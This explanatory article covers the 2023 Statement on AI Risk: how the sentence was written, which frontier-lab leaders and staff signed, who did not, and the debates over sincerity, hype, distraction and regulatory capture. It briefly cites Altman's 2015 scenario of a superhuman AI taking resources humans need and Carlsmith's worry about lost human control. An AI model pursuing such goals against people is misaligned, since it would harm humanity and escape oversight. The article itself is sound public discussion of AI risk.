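# AI Lab Leaders and Staff Who Signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk

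## The sentence, how it was made and who signed it

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence open letter about the danger that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023 with more than 350 signatures. The signatories included the heads of three frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (maker of Claude). Dozens of their employees also signed. Company heads rarely warn that their own line of work might kill everyone, and people have argued ever since about what the lab signatories meant by it. Some saw the warning as overdue candour, some saw it as marketing, and others think it was sincere but that the people who gave it did not act on it.

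### The wording

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Nearly every part of the sentence leaves room for disagreement. "Mitigating" a risk means making it smaller, which is weaker than preventing it and much weaker than stopping the work that creates it. A lab can count its own safety research as mitigation. People with any level of worry can also support mitigation. David Krueger, the machine-learning researcher who proposed the sentence and signed it, told Mattila, in an interview for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that the end of humanity was more likely than not on the current trajectory. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, also signed, and he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 2 per cent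 in the spring of 2023.

"Extinction" is the strongest word in the sentence. Read literally, it means the death of all humans, so a very bad accident or mass unemployment would not qualify. But Bruce Schneier, a signatory and well-known writer on computer security, explained on his blog soon afterwards that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had not focused on the word "extinction". If a professional writer could sign without focusing on that word, a signature is fairly weak evidence of what a signatory believed about extinction in particular. The phrase "from AI" is also loose, since it covers both a system that escapes control and a person who uses one to do harm.

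The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", so the signatories did not have to agree that it should be the top one. They also did not have to agree on who should prioritize it.

The comparison at the end puts AI in a class of public problems without equating their probabilities, so someone who thought nuclear war far likelier than an AI disaster could still sign. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, describing a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained the two examples. He said the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so it made sense to set up institutions early for AI. He also said states had reduced the danger of nuclear war by cooperating, and he wanted the same level of effort for AI.

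The sentence contains no probability or date, does not describe how AI might cause extinction, and proposes no policy. On the day the statement was published, German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* made much the same complaint, noting that the text included nothing about what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should be responsible for doing so.

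CAIS left these things out on purpose. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quoted Hendrycks as saying that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list dilutes the message. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, quoted him as saying that with a longer text, "people might object to small details." Hendrycks hoped that policy ideas would come afterwards. As a result, outsiders can learn very little from a signature about what the signer would support, and this caused most of the later quarrel over the Statement.

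### From one sentence to several hundred names

The idea of using a single sentence came from Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, who thought it would draw wider agreement than a letter. He had been worried about AI risk for a decade. Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that he discovered deep learning through Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio. (Hinton and Bengio share a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks.) Krueger had hoped experts would explain why he need not worry about extinction, but he found that hardly anyone in the field was thinking about it.

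CAIS organised the statement. The sentence's adjective "societal-scale" seems to come from the organisation's stated mission, which is to reduce societal-scale risk from AI. Time's *Dan Hendrycks* describes the CAIS director as dividing his time between safety research, bringing more people into that research, and briefing policymakers and the public.

Roose reports that CAIS first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that same month so that he could speak more freely. It then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed it. By then, an academic had proposed the statement and a non-profit was circulating it, and nothing in Roose's account suggests that a company commissioned it.

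In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI, had published an earlier open letter asking all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This pause letter also called for independent audits and for tracking of large pools of computing power. It eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but few people at the leading labs signed. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer replied that the 22-word Statement on AI Risk hardly contains more nuance, although it doesn't call for a pause.

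That is probably the main reason people at the labs signed. The worry behind the two texts was similar, and several people signed both, including Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Bill Gates had declined to sign the pause letter, saying that asking one group to pause would not solve the challenges, but he signed the Statement. Lab staff had another obstacle to signing in March besides the request for a pause. The earlier letter accused the labs of "an out-of-control race", and their staff would understandably not have wanted to sign that, whatever they thought about extinction.

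CAIS checked signatures by email confirmation or personal contact. People who used the web form had to verify a work address before their signature was valid. In the first days, some signers overlooked the confirmation message, other submissions came from addresses that the organisers could not link to the person named, and supporters complained that new names were slow to appear.

CAIS also published only the names of people above a certain standing, because it believed a selective list would carry more authority. The standard was not very high, since the list includes a professor of art at Wright State University and an assistant professor of health and exercise science at Kean University. Rank seems to have mattered little among lab staff, as ordinary research engineers are listed alongside vice-presidents. But because names were filtered, the list can't be used as a poll of any group,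 including lab employees.

### Counting the lab signatories

The fullest stored copy of the list dates from October 2024 and shows roughly 690 names before it cuts off at a "Show More" button. The affiliations printed under the names place 29 signatories at OpenAI, 15 at Anthropic and 64 at Google DeepMind, 108 in total. A mirror of the Center for AI Safety page from 31 May 2023, the day after publication, shows 58 from the three labs. That copy is cut off in the same way, so some of the apparent growth could come from names that were already on the list but hidden.

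| Lab | Visible on 31 May 2023 | Visible in October 2024 | Chief executives and co-founders (2024 copy) | Safety, policy or governance in the job title (2024 copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 29 | 4 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 33 | 64 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 58 | 108 | 12 | 10 |

These are minimum figures. The list describes Aaronson only as a Texas professor, though he was on leave at OpenAI to work on safety at the time, so a strict count for OpenAI would be at least 30. The 29 do not include Adam D'Angelo, who sat on OpenAI's board and ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The 64 do not include 22 people whom the list places elsewhere in Google. That division was new, since Google had formed Google DeepMind only in April 2023 by merging two research groups.

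CAIS edited some entries after publication. For example, it changed Audrey Tang's from Taiwan's "Minister of Digital Affairs" to "Digitalminister.tw". The lab entries, however, seem not to have been updated. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, but a January 2026 copy of the CAIS page, which has only about 50 names, still lists him as the company's chief scientist. This is useful here because the list shows where people worked when they signed.

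The twelve at the top are the three chief executives and nine other co-founders. Three of the nine were from OpenAI (Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba), and five were from Anthropic (its president, Daniela Amodei, along with Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown). The ninth was Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, signed as head of another company, Inflection AI. Other senior executives also signed, including Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer.

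Safety researchers are harder to count. Ten people have job titles that mention alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend), policy, governance or responsibility. They include Jan Leike, who led the alignment team at OpenAI, and Rohin Shah, who led one at Google DeepMind. But many others have more general titles. The table counts none at Anthropic, although the safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez are on the list as "Research Scientist" and "Team Lead". At OpenAI, 14 of the 29 are listed only as "Member of Technical Staff", a title that covered Leo Gao and Collin Burns, who worked on alignment, as well as Jason Wei, whose best-known research was on getting language models to reason better.

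The lab signatories included not only safety staff and a few executives but also people whose daily work was to make the models stronger or to sell them. Nicholas Joseph led pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities from large amounts of text. Mark Chen was head of frontiers research at OpenAI, and Srinivas Narayanan was a vice-president of engineering there. Tris Warkentin directed product management at Google DeepMind. Shyamal Anadkat belonged to OpenAI's "Go To Market" staff, whose job is to get products to customers. The list can't show how common their view was among colleagues, because the signatories were volunteers and the names were filtered.

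News coverage led with the chief executives, which gives a slightly false picture, because the Statement as a whole was not an industry document. About 390 of the visible names are academics, more than three for every lab signatory. Five of the 108 lab signatories also held university posts, including Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic. Many of the academics, including physicists, philosophers and professors of medicine, had nothing to do with building AI.

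### Who did not sign

Meta was the most conspicuous absence. Yann LeCun, who led its AI research and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed by the day of publication and is not among the visible names in 2024. He thought the fear of extinction was misplaced. None of Meta's other leaders appears either, which CAIS pointed out in its press release. The Decoder quoted that line as "Meta has not signed", but the version on the CAIS site reads "leaders from Meta have not signed". CAIS seems to have changed the wording, probably because two Meta employees appeared on the list. Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist, and Angie French, a director of marketing science, are in the October 2024 copy but not in the visible part of the May 2023 one.

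Musk is absent from the visible names, which is odd because he had signed the more demanding letter two months before. The names do include Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of his AI company xAI. They probably signed later, since they do not appear in the May 2023 copy and xAI had not yet launched publicly at that point. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group and taught machine learning to a very large online audience, is also absent. Like LeCun, he did not regard extinction as a priority.

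The heads of the big companies behind the labs did not sign either. The chief technology officer and chief scientific officer of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, are on the list, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, is not. Google's Sundar Pichai does not appear, though one of his senior vice-presidents, James Manyika, does. No visible signatory is listed as affiliated with Amazon, Apple or the chipmaker Nvidia.

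Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and one of its founders, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on policy, are surprisingly absent from the visible names in all three copies. Their names could be below the "Show More" button, but CAIS put most of the famous people near the top, so they probably never signed. Their absence does not show that they disagreed with the Statement. A week before it came out, Brockman had joined Altman and Sutskever in a blog post proposing an international body for AI safety, modeled on the agency that oversees nuclear energy.

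## The case that signing was honest and useful

People who defend the Statement mainly credit it with ending a long silence. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction was "a taboo topic" and researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He believes this held back public discussion of the risk by years.

On the day of publication, Hendrycks similarly told Roose that the Statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had raised their concerns only in private, and that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". "Coming-out" describes ordinary staff better than the most famous signatories, since Altman and Legg had both discussed extinction in public years earlier.

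### Why a list can do more than one brave person

On the Statement's web page, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge that a concern is shared affects who dares to voice it.

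Ten researchers might all privately think that AI could cause extinction, but each might say so publicly only after a certain number of others had.

| Researchers | Others who must speak first | Before a joint list | After a joint list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Silent | Sign the list |
| 3 | 4 | Silent | Speak |
| 2 | 7 | Silent | Speak |
| 1 | 20 | Silent | Silent |

Before the list, nobody speaks because nobody will go first, and an outsider would conclude that nobody is worried. One person speaking out, even a famous professor from outside the group, doesn't fix this, because it only raises the count to one and three are needed.

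Now suppose an organiser writes privately to the four researchers who will each speak up only if three others do, and promises to publish only if all four agree. They sign. Once their names are published, the three who were waiting for four others speak up, and then so do the two who were waiting for seven. Nine of the ten have now spoken, and none of them has changed their mind about AI.

A public list worked better than an anonymous survey would have, because everyone could see the names and knew that everyone else could see them too. Suppose each researcher had instead received a private email saying that all ten were worried. Each would know this but not whether the others had read the email, and so would still expect the rest to keep quiet.

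CAIS did something like this when it took the text to Hinton and a few other prominent people before taking it to the labs. It is harder to say how much difference the list itself made, because people were already starting to speak publicly. The pause letter had come out two months earlier, and Hinton had left Google at the start of May. But few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter, so the Statement was probably the first chance most people there had to speak out alongside others.

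The mechanism would also bring a shared worry into the open whether or not the worry was correct. And if some people became worried only because they saw impressive names on a list, counting their signatures as further evidence would count the same opinion twice.

### Was it against their interest?

Defenders of the lab signatories argue that a company head who says his industry might kill everyone probably means it, because he has strong reason to keep quiet. American courts sometimes use similar reasoning to admit hearsay they would otherwise exclude. If a statement damaged the person who made it, they may allow it because people seldom say such things unless they believe them.

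The strength of this argument depends on how many people would sign without believing the warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of worried executives would sign but only 5 per cent of unworried ones, because signing has a downside for them. A worried executive is then twelve times as likely to sign as an unworried one, and a reader who started at even odds should be about 92 per cent confident that a signatory is worried. If signing has no downside, perhaps 30 per cent of the unworried would sign. A worried executive is then only twice as likely to sign, and the reader's confidence falls to 67 per cent.

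Signing seems to have carried little risk for the chief executives. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had already met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month to discuss AI regulation. Altman had then told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and had supported government licences for the largest models. The Statement went further than his testimony by using the word "extinction", but it did not call on the labs to do anything. A government that took the sentence literally could have restricted their business, which was a real but remote risk, although critics think the labs stood to gain from regulation.

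Staff are a more complicated case. An engineer who calls the company's product dangerous normally risks more than a chief executive does, because the engineer has a boss. But employees of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind who signed were publicly agreeing with the head of their company, which rarely hurts a career. Signing would have taken more nerve before they knew the boss would sign, but Roose's account doesn't establish who signed first.

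The signers with the most to lose were probably outside those three labs. Two Meta employees signed despite LeCun's views, some academics had spent years in the atmosphere Krueger described, and Hinton had given up his job. The argument that people who signed against their own interests were sincere works fairly well for signers like these, but rather badly for the three chief executives. The executives' sincerity is easier to judge from what they and their colleagues said when they had much less to sell.

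### What signatories said before there were products

Legg's statement is the oldest. It comes from *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, for which Kruel began in 2011 to put a standard set of questions to people who thought about the subject. Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Kruel asked how likely human extinction was if people built AI badly. Taking this to mean extinction within about a year of human-level AI, Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also saw a danger in raising the alarm, because by the time mainstream researchers worried about the issue, companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

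Altman (2015) was blunter, writing in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. The machine would not have to be evil, he argued, because it might seek resources that humans were using. He compared this to people washing their hands without bearing the bacteria any ill will. He wrote that surviving the development of such a machine "may not be possible".

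Altman published this before OpenAI existed, so he was not advertising its models, but he was already thinking about how the public would receive such warnings. The lawsuit that Musk later brought against OpenAI made some of their correspondence public, including a June 2015 message in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. In it, Altman planned a new AI lab and wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also advised holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way, when he could present it as something the work had led him to think about. The email is decent evidence both that he cared about safety in private and that he timed his public statements for effect.

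The same month, Altman told a conference audience that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also records his more sober remark that in President Obama's place he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

Amodei's early record is milder. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design. Their running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it was told only to move a box. Olah and another co-author, Schulman, would also sign the Statement. But the paper deliberately avoided superintelligent machines, on the ground that such scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions", so it was not an early warning of extinction.

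In an interview published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei said he did not rule out the extreme scenarios but preferred problems that researchers could test at once. A year later, when OpenAI was still a non-profit with about 55 staff, he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity. But he disagreed with people who thought this was the default outcome. He called it a "tail risk", an unlikely event bad enough to plan for, and compared safety research to installing a fire alarm. He thought there was perhaps a more than 50 per cent chance that AGI would become clearly safe to build as it drew nearer.

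The 2023 sentence doesn't commit signatories to any particular probability, so all three men could have signed it in the year they made these remarks. The remarks show that the lab leaders did not invent the fear in 2023 to promote their chatbots. They don't show why the leaders repeated it then, and a few founders' old interviews aren't evidence that the other hundred or so lab signatories were sincere.

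### What so short a text can hide

Schneier's case is the best-known embarrassment for the Statement. Two days after it came out, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the headlines had surprised him. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote. He had thought that society could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar", and he admitted that he had focused on that comparison instead of the word "extinction".

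Although he had signed the Statement, he went on to agree with much of the criticism of it from Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off, and they wanted more weight given to the harm AI was already doing. He concluded that he "should also learn not to sign on to group statements."

Hendrycks's defence, that the statement had to be short to attract a broad range of signatories, is reasonable. A letter that said how and when a catastrophe would happen and how to prevent it might have attracted only people already in the same small circle. A group can break a taboo without agreeing on those details, as long as its members agree on a basic claim.

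The defence doesn't quite apply to Schneier, though, because he disagreed with one of the few words in the text. Adding a line saying that extinction meant the death of all humans might have lost CAIS his signature and a few others like it, but the list would have been easier to interpret. Readers could also have learned more if CAIS had asked every signatory for a rough probability and printed it beside their name. Busy people might have refused, and the numbers would have been imprecise, but Legg had given a range of 5 to 50 per cent in 2011 without overstating what he knew.

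The list published on 30 May 2023 made it common knowledge that a respectable scientist could sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but it did not show how many of the signatories meant it.

### Warning about AI while building it

An obvious objection is that lab signatories who believe the statement should stop building AI. Those who stay usually reply that someone else would build it anyway, and that it is better for careful people to be in the lead. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026) gives Amodei's version of this argument, which is that a safety-conscious lab should build the most powerful AI first so that it sets the cultural norms. Bau compares this to Google's "don't be evil" and other founding ideals that have aged badly, but he would rather hold the idealists to their word than mock them.

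The reasoning makes some sense. Suppose AI is coming whatever anyone does, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if a careless lab leads and 15 per cent if a careful one does. A careful lab that takes the lead then cuts the risk by a quarter. But if its arrival makes everyone rush, and that adds more than five percentage points to the risk, the world would have been safer without it. The argument therefore holds only if the technology is unstoppable, the new lab is more careful than its rivals, and its care reduces the risk by more than the extra competition raises it.

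Every lab in the race can persuade itself of all this. In an email of 25 May 2015, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman told Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes Musk complaining that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". By September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman were telling Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and that the company structure he wanted would let him become a dictator himself. Distrust of one lab had helped to produce several others by the time Amodei had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and Musk had started xAI.

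Krueger rejects the premise that nobody can stop the race. He told the Canadian committee that in the United States the main argument against stopping is that China would carry on, and he called that argument false. He said the supply chain for advanced AI chips is so concentrated that getting rid of the chips and the factories would be one simple way to end the race, and he thinks this would be worth doing if necessary. Rival governments might not agree to it, but his point exposes a weakness in the labs' argument, since people who say they build AI only because others would should be keen to find a way to stop the others.

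Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Sloan (2026), in *The architecture of a pause*, quotes the company's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and its promise to help build systems for checking that other developers had stopped. Howard, one of the critics Schneier had endorsed, was unimpressed. Willison (2026) reproduced his argument that the lab with the top model could slow things down at once by agreeing not to use that model for frontier research while giving everyone else access to it. Howard said Anthropic was doing the opposite. He doesn't want a slowdown, so he was testing the company's consistency. But his rule would stop frontier progress only if the next lab to have the top model followed it too, so the problem of rivals remains.

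Joe Carlsmith joined a lab despite accepting many of the objections. He is a philosopher who was at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, when the Statement came out. In late 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He wrote that Anthropic had "a serious chance" of causing or playing an important part in human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. He thought no company had an adequate plan, and the best plan he knew of was to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem. He also thought a wiser world would forbid all companies from building superintelligence for now.

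Carlsmith thinks the benefits of advanced AI, such as better medicine, do not currently justify the risk. The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else might build superintelligence instead, and he concedes that people abuse this argument. His example is someone who says that others will build it anyway but simply wants "to be part of the action".

Carlsmith also considered whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by defecting but all would do better if they all held back. Some theories of rational choice imply that Anthropic should then stop, because it should act as it wants every lab to act. Carlsmith answered that some competitors plan to keep going whatever anyone else does, so they would not stop even if Anthropic did. This is a better reply than plain fatalism, but it depends on a judgement about rivals that any of those rivals could also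 make about Anthropic.

Carlsmith's positive case is that a frontier lab can do some things more easily than outsiders, such as studying the most capable models, publishing evidence of dangerous behaviour and pressing for good regulation. He thought these benefits probably outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race, though he was "less sure than I'd like to be". He had also secured the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his work there. He used that freedom to write the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

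Some readers were not persuaded. One thought the piece read as a full justification for not taking the job. Another, responding to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares in the company when he might one day have to judge further training unsafe and lose a lot of money by saying so. Carlsmith had acknowledged that risk and planned to keep his finances in a state where he could afford to leave. He could not make a similar arrangement for Anthropic to drop out of the race, though he thought a time might come when it should, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

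## The charges of hype, distraction and regulatory capture

The Statement on AI Risk drew criticism within hours. Some called it advertising, some said it distracted from harm AI was already doing, and some suspected that the labs wanted laws to keep out competitors. Others didn't believe that AI could kill everyone. The same people often make several of these charges, but evidence against one may not answer the others. For example, a sincere warning can still distract from present harm, and the risk may be real even if the labs benefit from warning about it.

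### Hype

A warning that AI might end the world also implies that it is powerful, which is a selling point for AI companies. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for someone like Altman. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the remark when the Statement came out. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which promotes ethical AI, called the Statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" and thought they were bluffing, although he told the magazine that most of them meant well.

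Merchant's point is hard to deny because it concerns the effect of the words, and Altman could believe every one of them and still benefit. The stronger claim is that the lab leaders signed because it was good marketing. If it was, the chief executives of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta also had a reason to sign, since their companies all had AI to sell in 2023, yet none of them is among the visible names. This is only moderate evidence against the charge, because the warning may work better on investors and recruits, whom a young lab needs more than Microsoft does.

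Some of the better evidence on motive comes from a critic of the labs. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport dismisses the idea that OpenAI or Anthropic can build an AI beyond human control, so he could easily have called their warnings a sales pitch. He mentions OpenAI's interest in a stock market listing as a possible motive for its recklessness. But he wrote in 2026 that the more he talked to sources connected to the companies, the more he believed "their commitment to futurist ideas" was behind it.

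AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a more convincing version of the charge. It criticizes the promise of AGI, which AI firms constantly describe as close and which makes the industry's current course look inevitable. A company can promote that promise without mentioning that AGI might kill people.

### Distraction

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, put a dilemma to the signatories on the day of publication. If they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they thought runaway AI was a long way off, more urgent risks, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by power-hungry governments, should come first. Lazar and his co-authors also thought a person misusing AI would become dangerous well before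 an AI acting alone did. They asked why anyone should trust society to handle future risks from AI if it would not do the hard work of dealing with present ones.

Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, objected to hearing about the dangers of autonomous AI from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". In June 2023 Matteo Wong called AI doomerism "a decoy" in The Atlantic. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) explained that such a decoy could keep regulators busy stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has publicly considered allowing, instead of working on privacy, transparency or antitrust rules that would cost technology companies money.

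Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" Other defenders of the Statement added that people can recover from inequality or a concentration of power but not from extinction. This is a fair reason to give extinction extra weight if its probability is not tiny. The dilemma also leaves out a third position, that the danger may be years away but preparing for it will take years too.

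Few of the people arguing about whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries offered any data. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would not differ between groups.

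The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

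| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

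If the headlines caused distraction, these numbers should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points, is harder to dismiss because it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the third study was larger and did not reproduce it. People in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

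These experiments address only part of the charge. People can give every risk a higher score on a rating scale, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. The evidence on whether extinction risk displaced other concerns is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the Statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, so DAIR did not lose that donor. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 better supports the critics, since three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction.

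### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own rules to serve established firms. Lazar and colleagues raised the possibility in May 2023, and that autumn Ng and LeCun accused large AI companies of attempting it. In Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023), Ng said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He expected the fear to produce licensing requirements that would crush innovation. Futurism quotes LeCun as saying that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He warned that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

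Hassabis denied the charge. In NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he listed three kinds of risk that needed attention: near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of controlling AGI. He wanted to start on the last one early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". This is a reasonable case for regulating early, but it doesn't show that the rules DeepMind wanted would be fair to smaller rivals.

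Hinton answered Ng more simply, by pointing to his own departure from Google. LeCun responded that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open research and open models (quoted in Business Insider, *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023).

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already described this kind of alliance. *AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) compares it to Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they sold illegal drink. In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, the Baptists of AI are the missionaries of a moral panic and the bootleggers are those who take advantage of it.

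The comparison to Baptists and bootleggers has a place for the academics who made up most of the visible signatories. The charges of hype and capture otherwise fit them badly, because a philosophy professor, for example, has no chatbot to sell and no reason to fear competition from start-ups. Calling them Baptists implies that they were sincere but leaves open whether they were right. The accusers also had interests at stake. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its Llama models, and Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that licensing might burden.

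The companies' requests to lawmakers are better evidence than guesses about their motives, but "capture" can mean two things. A company may want strict rules that it can afford and its rivals can't, as Ng and LeCun alleged, or it may want weak rules, perhaps ones that override stricter laws elsewhere. Warning about extinction helps a company argue for strict rules. It weakens the case for lax ones, unless it earns the company enough trust to be included in writing the rules. The Los Angeles Times noted that Facebook had once asked for regulation and then got "a seat at the table".

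#### From licences to "disastrous"

In May 2023 the accusation of wanting strict rules looked plausible, because Altman asked the Senate for licences, as a company with that aim would. But in a blog post that month, he, Brockman and Sutskever asked governments to exempt companies and open-source projects below a high threshold of capability. Most of the small developers Ng worried about could therefore have carried on, but a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would have needed permission.

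Altman's conduct in Europe fits the charge of regulatory capture less well. DW reported that he threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union because its planned AI law went too far, and then partly withdrew the threat. If he had wanted heavy rules as a barrier to rivals, he should have welcomed the law. He seems to have supported regulation in general more than this particular law, which others had drafted.

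California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was a better test of the regulatory capture charge. It would have applied mainly to models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and could have faced legal action over catastrophic harm. Ng and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill as a threat to open source. If OpenAI wanted expensive rules to hold back competitors, it should have supported the bill, but it opposed it too, arguing that such rules should be federal and that the bill might drive talent out of California.

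Anthropic took a middle position. It asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* notes that the two AI bills he signed in 2026 lack the vetoed bill's "kill switch" requirement. Anthropic's lukewarm support for a weakened bill fits almost any theory of its motives, but OpenAI's opposition counts against the version of regulatory capture that Ng and LeCun had in mind.

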